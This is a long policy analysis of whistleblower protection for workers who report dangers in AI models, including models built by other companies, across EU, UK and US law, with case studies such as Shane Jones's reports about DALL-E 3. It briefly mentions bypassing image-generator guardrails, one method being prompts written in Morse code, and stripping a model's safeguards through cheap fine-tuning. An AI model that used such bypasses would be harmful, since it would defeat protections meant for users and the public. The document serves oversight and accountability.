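The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and helps providers show that they comply with the Act, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has to show compliance in another way.

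The chapter's whistleblower provision covers fewer models than the Directive. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Measure 8.3 refers to "not retaliating in any form" against a person who gives authorities information about "systemic risks stemming from their models". "Their" refers to the signatories, and the glossary limits "model" to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the provision covers only a signatory's own models of that kind. If Google hosted a competitor's model, the wording would not cover a Google engineer who reported a danger in it.

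The provision is also weaker than an ordinary promise. Signatories commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", and the Code lists non-retaliation as one example of it. The list ends with "and/or", so a company could argue that other examples, such as staff surveys, are enough to meet the commitment. An employee who suffers retaliation cannot sue under the Code.

The Code's wording is broad, though, in whom and what it covers. It refers to "any person" who learned the information while working for the signatory, which should include contractors, and it does not require that the person work in Europe. It also covers information about a risk, even if there has been no breach. An engineer in California who reports one of their employer's models to the AI Office may have no claim under the Directive but could still cite the Code.

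The chapter also requires signatories to tell users, companies that modify their models and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the signatory or the authorities. A bank could use such a channel to report that a model had caused a major breach of its systems. But the Code does not stop the bank from punishing an employee who sends the report without permission.

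### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its whistleblower channel on November 24, 2025. The channel accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any official EU language, and a secure inbox lets the Office ask questions without learning who sent the report. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can use the channel if they are "professionally connected" to a provider of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the Office supervises. They can report harmful practices or other violations of the Act.

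A customer's employee could plausibly be "professionally connected" to the developer. AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, says it is open to anyone who learned the information in a professional context, including contractors and suppliers. People outside the EU can also use it, but AIWI warns that they do not gain the Directive's protection, which depends on having an employment contract under EU law.

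The right authority depends on whose conduct the worker is reporting. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists "providers or deployers" of directly supervised systems among those who can be reported through the channel. But after the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same corporate group. Most other deployers answer to national authorities. An employee whose bank misuses a chatbot it bought should therefore normally report the bank to a national authority. Reports that the developer of the underlying model has neglected its duties should go to the AI Office.

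A worker who reports to the wrong authority should not usually lose protection. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national ones, and a national authority that can't deal with a report must pass it to one that can. The AI Office has committed to confirming receipt within seven working days, telling the whistleblower within fourteen whether it is the competent authority, and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

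A separate channel, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, lets a business that builds an AI system on another provider's model complain that the provider has breached its duties. This channel is not anonymous, and because the business makes the complaint, it does not suit an employee whose managers want to stay silent. A third channel, the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, is open to any person or organization, but it also requires a name and excludes complaints about general-purpose model duties.

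### When a company modifies another company's model

A company that fine-tunes another company's model may become the provider of the modified version. As an indicative test, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat the company as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines show how the AI Office intends to apply the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

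Suppose company B trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and company C trains it further with 4 × 10^25. C passes the test because it used more than one third of B's figure, or about 2.7 × 10^25, so it becomes the provider of the modified model. On the natural reading of California's law, neither company would be a frontier developer.

Now suppose B's model took 2 × 10^26 operations and C adds 10^24. One third of B's figure is about 6.7 × 10^25. C has used less than 2% of that, so B remains the only provider of the model.

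If C does not know how much computation B used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If C fine-tunes the second model with 5 × 10^24 operations, it becomes a provider when it cannot find out or estimate B's figure, but not when it knows the figure.

C's employees can report a breach by B or C in either case, because the Directive covers other organizations. Once C is the provider of a model with systemic risk, it has its own duty to assess and mitigate the risks of the version it has made. An employee who sees C ignore a dangerous test result can then report C, and the AI Office's channel clearly covers the complaint. If C has signed the Code, Measure 8.3 also applies, because the modified model is one of "their models".

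The test works less well for dangerous modifications that take little compute. A company can often remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Suppose B has taken every reasonable precaution and C removes the safeguards with 10^22 operations. C is not the model's provider, and B may have met all its duties, so C's employee knows of a serious danger but may struggle to identify a breach. The employee could argue that B should have anticipated such changes, especially if B published the weights, or that C's finished product breaks some other rule. Stronger arguments make it easier to show reasonable grounds for the report.

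### The United Kingdom

Neither Article 87 nor the Directive applies in the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU. The main whistleblower law there is the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The 1998 Act protects workers in every industry in Great Britain and mentions no particular technology. Northern Ireland has similar legislation.

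A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show at least one of the following:

- a criminal offense;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to any individual's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- the deliberate concealment of any of these.

The disclosure can concern something that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The fourth item protects reports of danger even if no law has been broken, and "any individual" includes people unconnected with the employer. A worker could use it to report danger from a frontier model, a small model or a faulty X-ray program.

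The Act does not require the employer to be at fault. In *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a disclosure about someone other than the employer breaking the law could qualify. The reported failure can also take place abroad, which matters because most frontier developers are American. A bank employee in London could report a danger from a model that a Californian company trained and runs in the United States.

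The Act also protects workers who disclose a problem to their employer, or to another person they reasonably believe is mainly responsible for it. They do not have to go to the authorities first. Unlike SB 53, the Act therefore protects an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model and tells the competitor.

Going to a regulator is harder, because the worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true. The government keeps a list of "prescribed persons" and the subjects each one covers. The Health and Safety Executive covers risks to the public from people's work, and the Information Commissioner covers data protection. Neither specializes in frontier AI, so a worker worried that a model could help make weapons may be unsure whom to approach. The Act sets stricter conditions for disclosures to journalists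 or other outsiders, but relaxes them for exceptionally serious failures.

The main uncertainty for reports about AI is what "likely" means. In *Kraus v Penson*, a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted it as more probable than not. An employer could argue that a nerve agent attack using its model is possible but improbable. The worker has a good reply, because the Act's test is whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, and a model can endanger people even if nobody is ever hurt. This reply is stronger for a model already on sale than for one that managers are still deciding whether to release.

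The Act voids any part of an agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Employees dismissed for making one can bring a claim however recently they started the job, and there is no cap on compensation. The Act also protects many agency workers and contractors, but not every self-employed person or outside organization that the Directive covers.

Recent British reforms have not focused on AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of subjects that workers are protected for reporting, with effect from April 2026. A backbench bill introduced in 2025 proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, which could help AI workers find the right regulator. But the list of qualifying dangers is already broad enough to cover those from any model.

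### The four test cases

The cases are meant to involve no breach of the law, but that is hard to maintain in the EU because failing to mitigate a systemic risk is itself a breach. The EU column therefore shows when the facts would give the employee reasonable grounds to allege a breach. The British column applies the health and safety ground, on the assumption that the report is in the public interest.

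| Case | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A's employee reports on A's frontier model | Yes, because A's plan to release it probably breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risk | Yes |
| 2. A's employee reports on A's smaller model | Yes, if the model has systemic risk under EU rules; otherwise only if A breaches another EU rule | Yes |
| 3. A's employee reports on B's model, which A hosts or uses | Yes, if A or B appears to be breaching EU law | Yes |
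| 4. D's employee reports on B's model | Yes, if B or D appears to be breaching EU law and, for a breach by B, the employee has been in contact with B through work | Yes |

In Case 2, the EU's lower threshold helps some employees. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is too small to be a frontier model in California or Illinois, but the AI Act presumes that it has systemic risk. If the model was trained with 10^24 operations, the employee would usually need either a Commission decision bringing it within the rules or a breach of a different duty.

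In Case 3, B's conduct matters as much as A's. If B sells a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent and has done little to prevent this, A's employee can report B even if A uses the model only to summarize documents. The employee must still meet the contact requirement, but an engineer who manages the hosting or works with B's technical staff will easily do so.

The contact requirement is a larger obstacle in Case 4. A bank employee who negotiates with B or sends it bug reports has clearly been in contact with B. One who only uses the finished chatbot has a weaker claim, and if the bank downloaded an open-weight model, its staff may never have dealt with B. A court could read "contact" broadly, since the Directive's purpose is to improve the enforcement of EU law, but the bank could use the wording to object. The bank employee does not have this problem in Britain, because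 the Act requires no connection between the worker and the company that built the model.

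## How do whistleblower laws in other industries treat products made by someone else?

Most federal whistleblower laws in the United States each apply to one industry, so Congress has repeatedly had to decide whether to bind only the companies that make a dangerous product or also those that sell and use it. The laws on aviation, nuclear energy, consumer products, motor vehicles and food differ on which companies they bind. But all five can protect a report about another company's product, usually provided the employee reasonably suspects a breach of safety law.

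### Aviation and nuclear energy

The aviation law, enacted in 2000, originally applied to any "air carrier or contractor or subcontractor of an air carrier" (U.S. Code, *Protection of employees providing air safety information*, 2001). A contractor meant a company that did safety-sensitive work for an airline. The law therefore protected an airline mechanic who reported that a new aircraft breached federal standards. It probably did not protect an engineer at the company that built the aircraft, unless that company also did safety-sensitive work for an airline.

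Congress closed this gap in December 2020, in an aircraft certification law that followed two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The current statute, 49 U.S.C. § 42121, applies to companies that hold federal certificates to design and build aircraft or to operate an airline, and to their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A report may concern "any violation or alleged violation" of aviation safety rules, and the statute does not require the violation to be the employer's own. It therefore protects a mechanic who reports the manufacturer, or a manufacturer's engineer who reports an airline for skipping inspections.

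California's SB 53 binds the makers of the largest models but not companies that only use them, which is the opposite of the gap in the original aviation law.

The nuclear law has covered operators and their contractors since 1978. The U.S. Code's *Employee protection* applies to companies that hold or have applied for a nuclear license, and to their contractors and subcontractors. A power company has to comply even if another company designed its reactor. The report must concern an alleged violation of federal nuclear law, but again the text does not specify whose violation, so a subcontractor's welder can report the plant's operator. In 2005 Congress added the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the commission's contractors and the Department of Energy to the list of employers, which gave the regulator's staff the same protection.

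### Consumer products and motor vehicles

Congress passed the consumer product law in 2008 after alarm about lead in children's toys, according to Zuckerman Law's *Consumer Product Safety Whistleblower Protection Law*. The text, reproduced in the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*, binds manufacturers, distributors, retailers and private labelers, which are companies that put their own brand on a product someone else made. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates retaliation complaints under all five laws.

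OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act* (2020) gives the example of a membership club that sells another company's trash cans under the club's own name. An employee tells a supervisor that the sharp edges of the lining are cutting customers. The law protects that report even though the club did not design or build the trash can. The nearest equivalents in AI would be a cloud company that sells access to a competitor's model, or a software company that puts its own name on a chatbot running on someone else's model.

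OSHA also describes a pharmacist at a grocery store who refuses to sell a painkiller because the new packaging has no child-safety warning. Drugs are not consumer products under this law, but their packaging is, so the law can protect the pharmacist. A similar distinction between an AI model and the software that contains it would help an employee who reports a dangerous model inside an ordinary word processor.

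The consumer product law does not cover businesses that only use a product. If a worker at a nursery finds that a toy contains lead, this law does not stop the nursery from firing the worker for reporting it, because the nursery neither makes nor sells toys.

Similarly, the motor vehicle law binds manufacturers, part suppliers and dealerships, but not a company that only drives the cars, such as a taxi company. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2020) counts a maker of child car seats as a part supplier and a shop that sells new tires to drivers as a dealership.

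This law protects a wider range of reports. The text in OSHA's *Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21)* covers information about "any motor vehicle defect", as well as breaches of the rules. An employee does not have to show that anyone broke the law, or that the defect is in the employer's own product. A dealership mechanic who finds a fault in an airbag can report it whether the carmaker or a supplier was responsible.

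### Food

The 2011 food law covers the widest range of businesses. Under the U.S. Code's *Employee protections*, it applies to any company engaged in the "manufacture, processing, packing, transporting, distribution, reception, holding, or importation of food". "Holding" means storage, so even a warehouse that only stores food has to comply. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act* (2022) adds that the law covers farms, restaurants and grocery stores.

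The food law also covers independent testing laboratories, as the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board confirmed in *Byron v. I.E.H. Laboratories* in 2016. OSHA's guidance describes a laboratory worker who complains that the lab's method cannot reliably find salmonella in a client's peanut butter. The laboratory may not punish the worker for complaining. An outside organization that evaluates AI models is in much the same position as the laboratory. The law offers less help if the client retaliates by taking its business elsewhere, because it prohibits discrimination in pay and working conditions, which does not include the loss of a client.

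The food law also shows why it matters to distinguish the employers a law binds from the products a report may be about. It binds only employers that handle food, but their employees can report any violation of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which also regulates drugs, medical devices, cosmetics and tobacco. A supermarket employee could therefore use the law to report contaminated mascara on the store's shelves, but an employee of the factory that made the mascara could not, because the factory does not handle food.

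### Makers, sellers and users

| Industry | Employers bound | What a report may concern | Does the law bind a business that only uses the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Aircraft makers, airlines, and their contractors and suppliers | A violation of aviation safety law | Yes, if it is a certified airline |
| Nuclear energy | License holders and applicants, their contractors, and two federal agencies | A violation of nuclear law | Yes, if it needs a license |
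| Consumer products | Makers, importers, private labelers, distributors and retailers | A violation of product safety law | No |
| Motor vehicles | Makers, part suppliers and dealerships | A defect or a violation | No |
| Food | Any business that makes, moves, stores or serves food | A violation of food, drug or cosmetics law | Yes, if it handles food |

In test case 3, an AI developer hosts or uses a competitor's model. All five laws would protect an equivalent report in their own industries if the employee had reason to suspect a violation or, for vehicles, a defect. For example, an aircraft maker's engineer could report a suspected violation involving another company's engine.

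The laws differ on the equivalent of Case 4, in which the employer builds nothing. They bind airlines, reactor operators and restaurants, but not nurseries or taxi companies. One plausible reason is that an airline or a restaurant can endanger the public by handling a sound product badly, so Congress had to regulate its conduct anyway. With toys and cars, Congress mostly regulated the product up to the point of sale.

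None of the five laws lists another company as a permitted recipient of a report. An employee who warns an outside manufacturer without also telling the employer or the government takes the same risk as under SB 53.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the subsidiaries

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a corporate fraud law, led to the longest dispute over which employers a whistleblower law binds. Congress passed it after the collapse of Enron, an energy trader that had kept billions of dollars of debts and losses off its books by placing them in separate partnerships. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also collapsed (Carrier Management, 2014).

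The act's whistleblower section barred public companies and their contractors from retaliating against "an employee" who reported certain kinds of fraud. It did not mention subsidiaries. This was a serious omission because a large company may employ much of its staff through subsidiaries that have no publicly traded shares.

The Labor Department, which handled the complaints, read the section narrowly. It dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to Gitau and colleagues. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who had written the section, objected to these readings. In 2010, eight years after the law took effect, Congress amended the section through the Dodd-Frank Act to cover subsidiaries and affiliates. The amendment came too late for most of the people whose cases the department had dismissed.

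### Lawson v. FMR

The amendment left open whether the act protected employees of a public company's contractors. Jackie Hosang Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds under contract, and both alleged retaliation. The funds were public companies but, as is common in that industry, had few or no employees.

In *Lawson v. FMR Co., Inc* (Lynch, 2012), a federal appeals court ruled against the whistleblowers, holding that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) protected only the public company's own employees. A few months later, the Administrative Review Board reached the opposite conclusion in the case of Thomas Spinner, an internal auditor at a private auditing firm (Seyfarth, *DOL Rules That SOX Whistleblower Provision Covers Private Companies*, 2012).

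In March 2014, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Lawson and Zang. According to SCOTUSblog's *Coverage of SOX whistleblower protection is no longer Up in the Air*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion began with the act's goals of protecting investors and restoring trust in financial markets after Enron. She then reasoned from the text that when a law forbids a contractor to retaliate against "an employee", it ordinarily means the contractor's own employee.

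The Fidelity companies argued that Congress had mentioned contractors only to stop a public company from hiring an outside firm to do its firing. The Court saw no sign that this was a real problem. It also reasoned that such a firm would only carry out the public company's decision, so the public company would be liable anyway and, on the companies' reading, the word "contractor" would add nothing.

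Congress had modeled the section on the aviation law, which others had already interpreted to protect contractors' employees, and the Court took this as support for its reading. The Court also considered what Congress had learned from Enron. Ginsburg wrote that "fear of retaliation was the primary deterrent" to reporting by employees of Enron's contractors (quoted in Business Insurance's *Supreme Court cites Enron debacle in defense of contractor ruling*). Nearly all mutual funds operate without employees, so the narrow reading would have exempted a whole industry, which the Court thought Congress could not have intended (Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lawson v. FMR LLC*). Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result based on the text but declined to rely on legislative history.

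Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, considered the text ambiguous and gave more weight to the section's heading, which referred only to employees of publicly traded companies. She called the ruling's reach "stunning" and offered two examples, which ABA Journal's *Can whistleblower protections apply to law firms?* quotes. In one, a parent who works at Walmart fires a babysitter for saying the parent's teenage son may have taken part in an internet fraud. In the other, a small company that cleans a Starbucks demotes an employee for reporting a fraudulent invoice from another client. She argued that both workers could sue in federal court under the majority's reading.

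The majority replied that courts could limit the law, for instance by requiring more than a fleeting relationship before treating someone as a contractor. It did not choose a limit, because Lawson and Zang were well within any sensible one. Orrick's *Babysitters at the Gate* criticized this as incomplete. Two of the six kinds of misconduct an employee can report are mail fraud and wire fraud, which can cover almost any fraud, whether or not it affects shareholders.

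Orrick's criticism explains why the dissent's examples sound absurd. The cleaning company is bound because it works for Starbucks, but the invoice has nothing to do with Starbucks. The problem comes from covering many kinds of employers and many subjects at once, and a court can solve it by narrowing either one. In *Anthony v. Northwestern Mutual*, a federal judge in New York later narrowed the subjects by protecting contractors' employees only when they report wrongdoing by the public company. An article in the National Law Review called this limit overbroad.

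That ruling protects an employee who reports the client but not one who reports the employer, whereas a law that covers only the employer's own AI models would do the reverse. The ruling's approach would suit outside evaluators fairly well, since the company they need to report is usually the developer whose model they test. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which borrows the aviation law's complaint procedure, is more open to the dissent's objection because it covers nearly every private employer and any federal violation committed while using AI.

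### How far the comparison holds

The National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) cites the nuclear, airline and finance laws as precedents for an AI law. They are good precedents for giving an industry its own law and for protecting reports about other companies. But a law that copied their wording would leave most reports of AI dangers unprotected, because it would protect only reports of violations, and AI developers have few safety rules to violate.

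In the older industries, that requirement excludes fewer reports of danger than it seems to. Food law, for example, prohibits selling food that is contaminated or dangerous to health. OSHA's guidance describes an employee who reports a distributor for spraying lettuce with a chemical from boxes marked poisonous. Even if the law permits the chemical, the report qualifies as long as the employee reasonably believes it makes the lettuce unsafe to eat. There is no comparable general duty for AI models.

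The motor vehicle law comes closer to what AI workers need, because it protects reports of defects. But the word "defect" fits some of the gravest AI risks poorly. If a model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, its developer could argue that the model is working as designed. A law that refers to a danger to the public avoids that argument.

The older industries also have regulators that can act on a report. In its guidance, OSHA instructs investigators to send vehicle complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and food complaints to the Food and Drug Administration, so a dispute about a firing can alert the agency responsible for the hazard. Since 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration has been able to fine a company that disobeys an order to reinstate a whistleblower.

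The number of users also differs. Few companies hold an aviation certificate or a nuclear license, but a law that bound every business using a general-purpose model would bind a large part of the economy. One solution, modeled on the consumer product law, is to bind only companies that sell or host models. Another, modeled on the food law, is to bind everyone who handles the product. A bank that builds a public chatbot on a rented model resembles a restaurant cooking with a supplier's ingredients, because its customers are exposed to the output. A bank that uses the same model only to summarize its own documents is more like a nursery that bought a toy.

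The food law's record offers some evidence that broad coverage does not lead to a flood of cases. Between 2011 and 2016, 280 workers filed retaliation complaints under it, or about 47 a year, according to Food Safety News' *FSMA whistleblower clause protects those who report problems* (2017). OSHA counted 62 complaints that ended well for the employee and at least 165 that it dismissed or the worker withdrew. That is a small caseload for a law that covers farms, restaurants and supermarkets. However, it does not measure how many reports employers had to handle internally, and it may be low partly because few food workers knew about the law.

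Some of these laws already protect reports about AI that another company built, if the AI is part of a regulated product. Suppose a carmaker buys a driver-assistance system from an AI company, and an employee at a dealership learns that it often fails to detect cyclists at night. The employee can report this to the Department of Transportation as a vehicle defect, even though neither the dealership nor the carmaker trained the model. But if the dealership's sales chatbot would help a customer make a weapon, the motor vehicle law does not protect an employee who reports it, because the chatbot is not part of a car.

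## What have employees reported about models another company built?

Few employees have publicly reported a danger in a model another company built. The best-documented case is that of Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who warned in 2023 and 2024 about an image generator that ran on an OpenAI model. California's SB 53 would not have protected him even if Microsoft had built the model, because the law doesn't cover his job or the kind of harm he described. Most other public cases rely on anonymous sources, many of them in the US government.

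### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

Microsoft's Copilot Designer used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to turn written prompts into images, and Microsoft added its own safeguards. Jones, a software engineering manager, did not help develop the tool and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

Jones found a way around some of the guardrails meant to stop DALL-E 3 from producing harmful images. He told his managers on December 1, 2023, and they asked him to file a report in Microsoft's internal security system. In a reply the same day, which Jones later gave to GeekWire, Microsoft said the problem did not seem to affect its network or accounts, suggested that he submit feedback on OpenAI's website, and closed the case.

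Jones wrote to OpenAI through its website on December 9 and received no reply. On December 14 he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, in OpenAI's own products and for customers who paid for access. He told his managers about the letter because Microsoft had an observer on that board. His manager replied that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why by email. Jones deleted it, but says he never received the explanation.

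In late January 2024, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The news site 404 Media reported that a group sharing such images often used Microsoft Designer, which also relied on DALL-E 3. Jones wrote to two US senators, a member of the House and Washington State's attorney general on January 30, and later met Senate committee staff. On March 6 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to a committee of Microsoft's board. He attached the earlier letters to his board letter, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024).

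In December he had described a trick for getting around OpenAI's guardrails, but by March he was reporting what Microsoft's product did with ordinary prompts. For example, the words "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualized image of a woman, and a prompt about teenagers playing with assault rifles produced many pictures of armed children. He sent the board committee more than 200 examples. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool or, failing that, to add warnings and raise the age rating of its Android app from "E for Everyone".

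Jones also criticized Microsoft's system for reporting AI problems. Its Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five employees, and it didn't give them tracking numbers. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it.

### What the companies said and did

Microsoft said it investigated and found that Jones's technique did not bypass the filters in any of its own image generators. It had encouraged him to use OpenAI's reporting channels because the report concerned an OpenAI product, and a senior product leader had also passed on his feedback. OpenAI said it investigated immediately and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

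Those statements were about the December technique, and outsiders cannot tell from them who was right. The March complaint is easier to check. CNBC reproduced images like those Jones described, according to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, and OpenAI had acknowledged in its documentation that an early version of DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive images from harmless prompts.

Within two days of the March letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had used, including "pro choice" and the one about teenagers with rifles. Prompts for violent car crashes and Disney characters still worked. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* reported that a Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC the company was "putting additional controls in place". The FTC confirmed receiving the letter, but there is no public sign that it acted.

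Microsoft never withdrew the product over Jones's complaints, and he kept his job. OpenAI later met with him and publicly thanked him for finding another flaw, which let users get forbidden images by writing prompts in Morse code. The demand to delete his LinkedIn post is the only step against him that either side has made public.

### Would whistleblower laws have protected him?

Most of the AI laws came after Jones's reports, and he appears to have worked in Washington State. But suppose an employee made the same reports today in each of the other jurisdictions, and the employer fired them for it.

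SB 53's protection for disclosing dangers would not cover the report, because sexualized or violent images fall far below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, and someone who tests a product in their spare time is probably not a covered employee. The AI laws in Illinois and Connecticut would exclude the report for the same reasons.

California's general whistleblower law is more promising, especially for the letter to the FTC. Federal law prohibits deceptive trade practices, and Jones alleged that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe for everyone, including children, without disclosing risks it knew about. If he had reasonable cause to believe this marketing broke the law, the letter would qualify no matter who trained the model, because the violation would be Microsoft's own.

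The general laws of Illinois and New York also protect reports of a danger that the employer's practices create, and offering Copilot Designer to the public was Microsoft's practice. Microsoft's best argument would be that offensive pictures are not a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. Jones thought they were, and pointed to the psychological harm that images of armed teenagers could do to children. Jones's argument is more likely to succeed in Illinois, where the employee needs only a good faith belief.

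Under the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, Jones would have faced the same dispute over danger and would also have needed to point to a failure to respond. He had good grounds to believe Microsoft had failed to respond, because it closed his security report the day he filed it and kept offering the product. He could also have relied on the bill's protection for reports of federal violations.

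| Law | Would it protect a letter to a regulator? | Would it protect a report to OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, danger ground | No | No |
| California's general law | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the marketing was illegal | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Probably | Possibly, if it reached a supervisor there and the two companies had a contract |
| New York section 740 | Possibly | No |
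| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, with reasonable grounds to allege a breach of EU law, such as consumer protection rules | Possibly, if OpenAI opened its internal channel to suppliers' staff |
| UK law | Possibly, if the regulator's remit covers the problem | Probably, if the images were likely to endanger someone's health |

Microsoft staff told Jones to contact OpenAI, but most of these laws would not protect him for doing so. His LinkedIn post would be even harder to protect. The US laws in the table don't cover public posts, and the EU Directive probably wouldn't cover this one because Jones had not yet written to any authority.

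### Companies that build models and also offer their rivals'

Microsoft trains its own models, including the MAI series, and sells access to models from OpenAI and xAI. In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft announced that it had safety-tested xAI's model and would apply Microsoft's own content filter by default. Amazon trains the Nova models and sells Anthropic's Claude through its cloud service, Bedrock. Google trains Gemini and also sells Claude.

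Test case 3, in which an employee of one developer reports on another developer's model, could therefore arise in the ordinary business of the three largest cloud companies. SB 53 may not bind all of them, however, because LawAI's January 2026 count of frontier developers included none of the three. Engineers at a cloud company that is not a frontier developer have no more protection under the danger ground than a bank's staff, even if the company hosts several of the world's most powerful models.

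### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

The closest parallel to Jones's case also comes from Microsoft. In July 2025 its staff tested Grok 4 before offering it to customers, shortly after the Grok chatbot had posted praise of Hitler. Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) quotes a source who described some of the early results as "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a limited preview instead of a full release. The testers' warnings seem to have had some effect, but most of the US laws would not protect the source for speaking to the press.

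Staff in the US government raised similar concerns about Grok. A team at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government standards. Johnson resigned in early 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. The Pentagon said it looked forward to deploying Grok. In March, US senator Warren (2026) cited these warnings in a letter asking the defense secretary how the department would protect its classified systems.

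Testing models was part of these employees' jobs. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that employers may deny such people protection by arguing that they were "merely doing their job". SB 53, by contrast, protects only employees whose job is to deal with serious risks, which leaves out colleagues like Jones who come across a danger some other way.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses Elsa, an assistant built on Claude, in reviewing drugs and medical devices. Three employees said it cited studies that do not exist, according to a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025). The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reported that the agency's head of AI acknowledged the problem. Officials who spoke to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, asked for anonymity because they feared professional reprisal. One of them,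 a reviewer, was happy with the tool after uploading test reports for it to search, checking its answers and finding only two minor mistakes.

Other employees objected to how an organization used a model. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was using Grok to scan federal workers' messages for criticism of the president. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had reportedly received a warning about this, but the agency denied the claims.

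A group of Microsoft workers objected for months to the company's cloud services for the Israeli military. Using internal Microsoft data, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) found in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that the military was using OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft fired two workers in October 2024 for helping to organize an unauthorized vigil, so their dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation for reports about AI.

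Microsoft later cut off some services to an Israeli defense unit after reviewing allegations in *The Guardian*, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). In November 2025, the company gave employees a new internal channel for raising concerns about how its technology is developed and used, GeekWire reported. Jones had asked for a better reporting system more than a year earlier.

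None of these accounts describes an employer firing someone for reporting a dangerous flaw in another company's model.

### Why so few cases are public

The small number of public cases is weak evidence of how often employees notice problems. AIWI has published 22 case studies of AI whistleblowers, six of them named. Jones is the only named whistleblower who complained about another company's model, and the anonymous cases mostly concern the insiders' own companies. But AIWI searched for cases at leading AI and technology companies, then selected those involving AI safety or frontier developers, so it would probably have missed a hospital employee who complained about a chatbot the hospital had bought.

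Many reports about third-party models also never look like whistleblowing. A bank employee who finds a flaw may send the supplier a bug report, which the supplier may act on or ignore without anyone else finding out. Jones's complaint would have ended that way if he had stopped after writing to OpenAI through its website.

Other cases stay hidden because employees are afraid to report them, even at the companies that build the models. In October 2026, three safety researchers fired by OpenAI said their dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking up, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Employees of companies that only use AI may have even less reason to take the risk, since fewer laws protect them and journalists pay less attention to their employers.

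It is also possible that these employees seldom see a grave danger. Most public complaints about third-party models concern offensive content, factual errors or objectionable customers, not mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. There are too few known cases to tell whether such dangers are rare at companies that didn't develop the model or whether employees there don't report them.

### What each company's staff can see

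A developer's employees can learn about a danger before anyone outside the company has used the model. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to an Axios report summarized in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Customers had no access to these models, so they could not have raised the concern.

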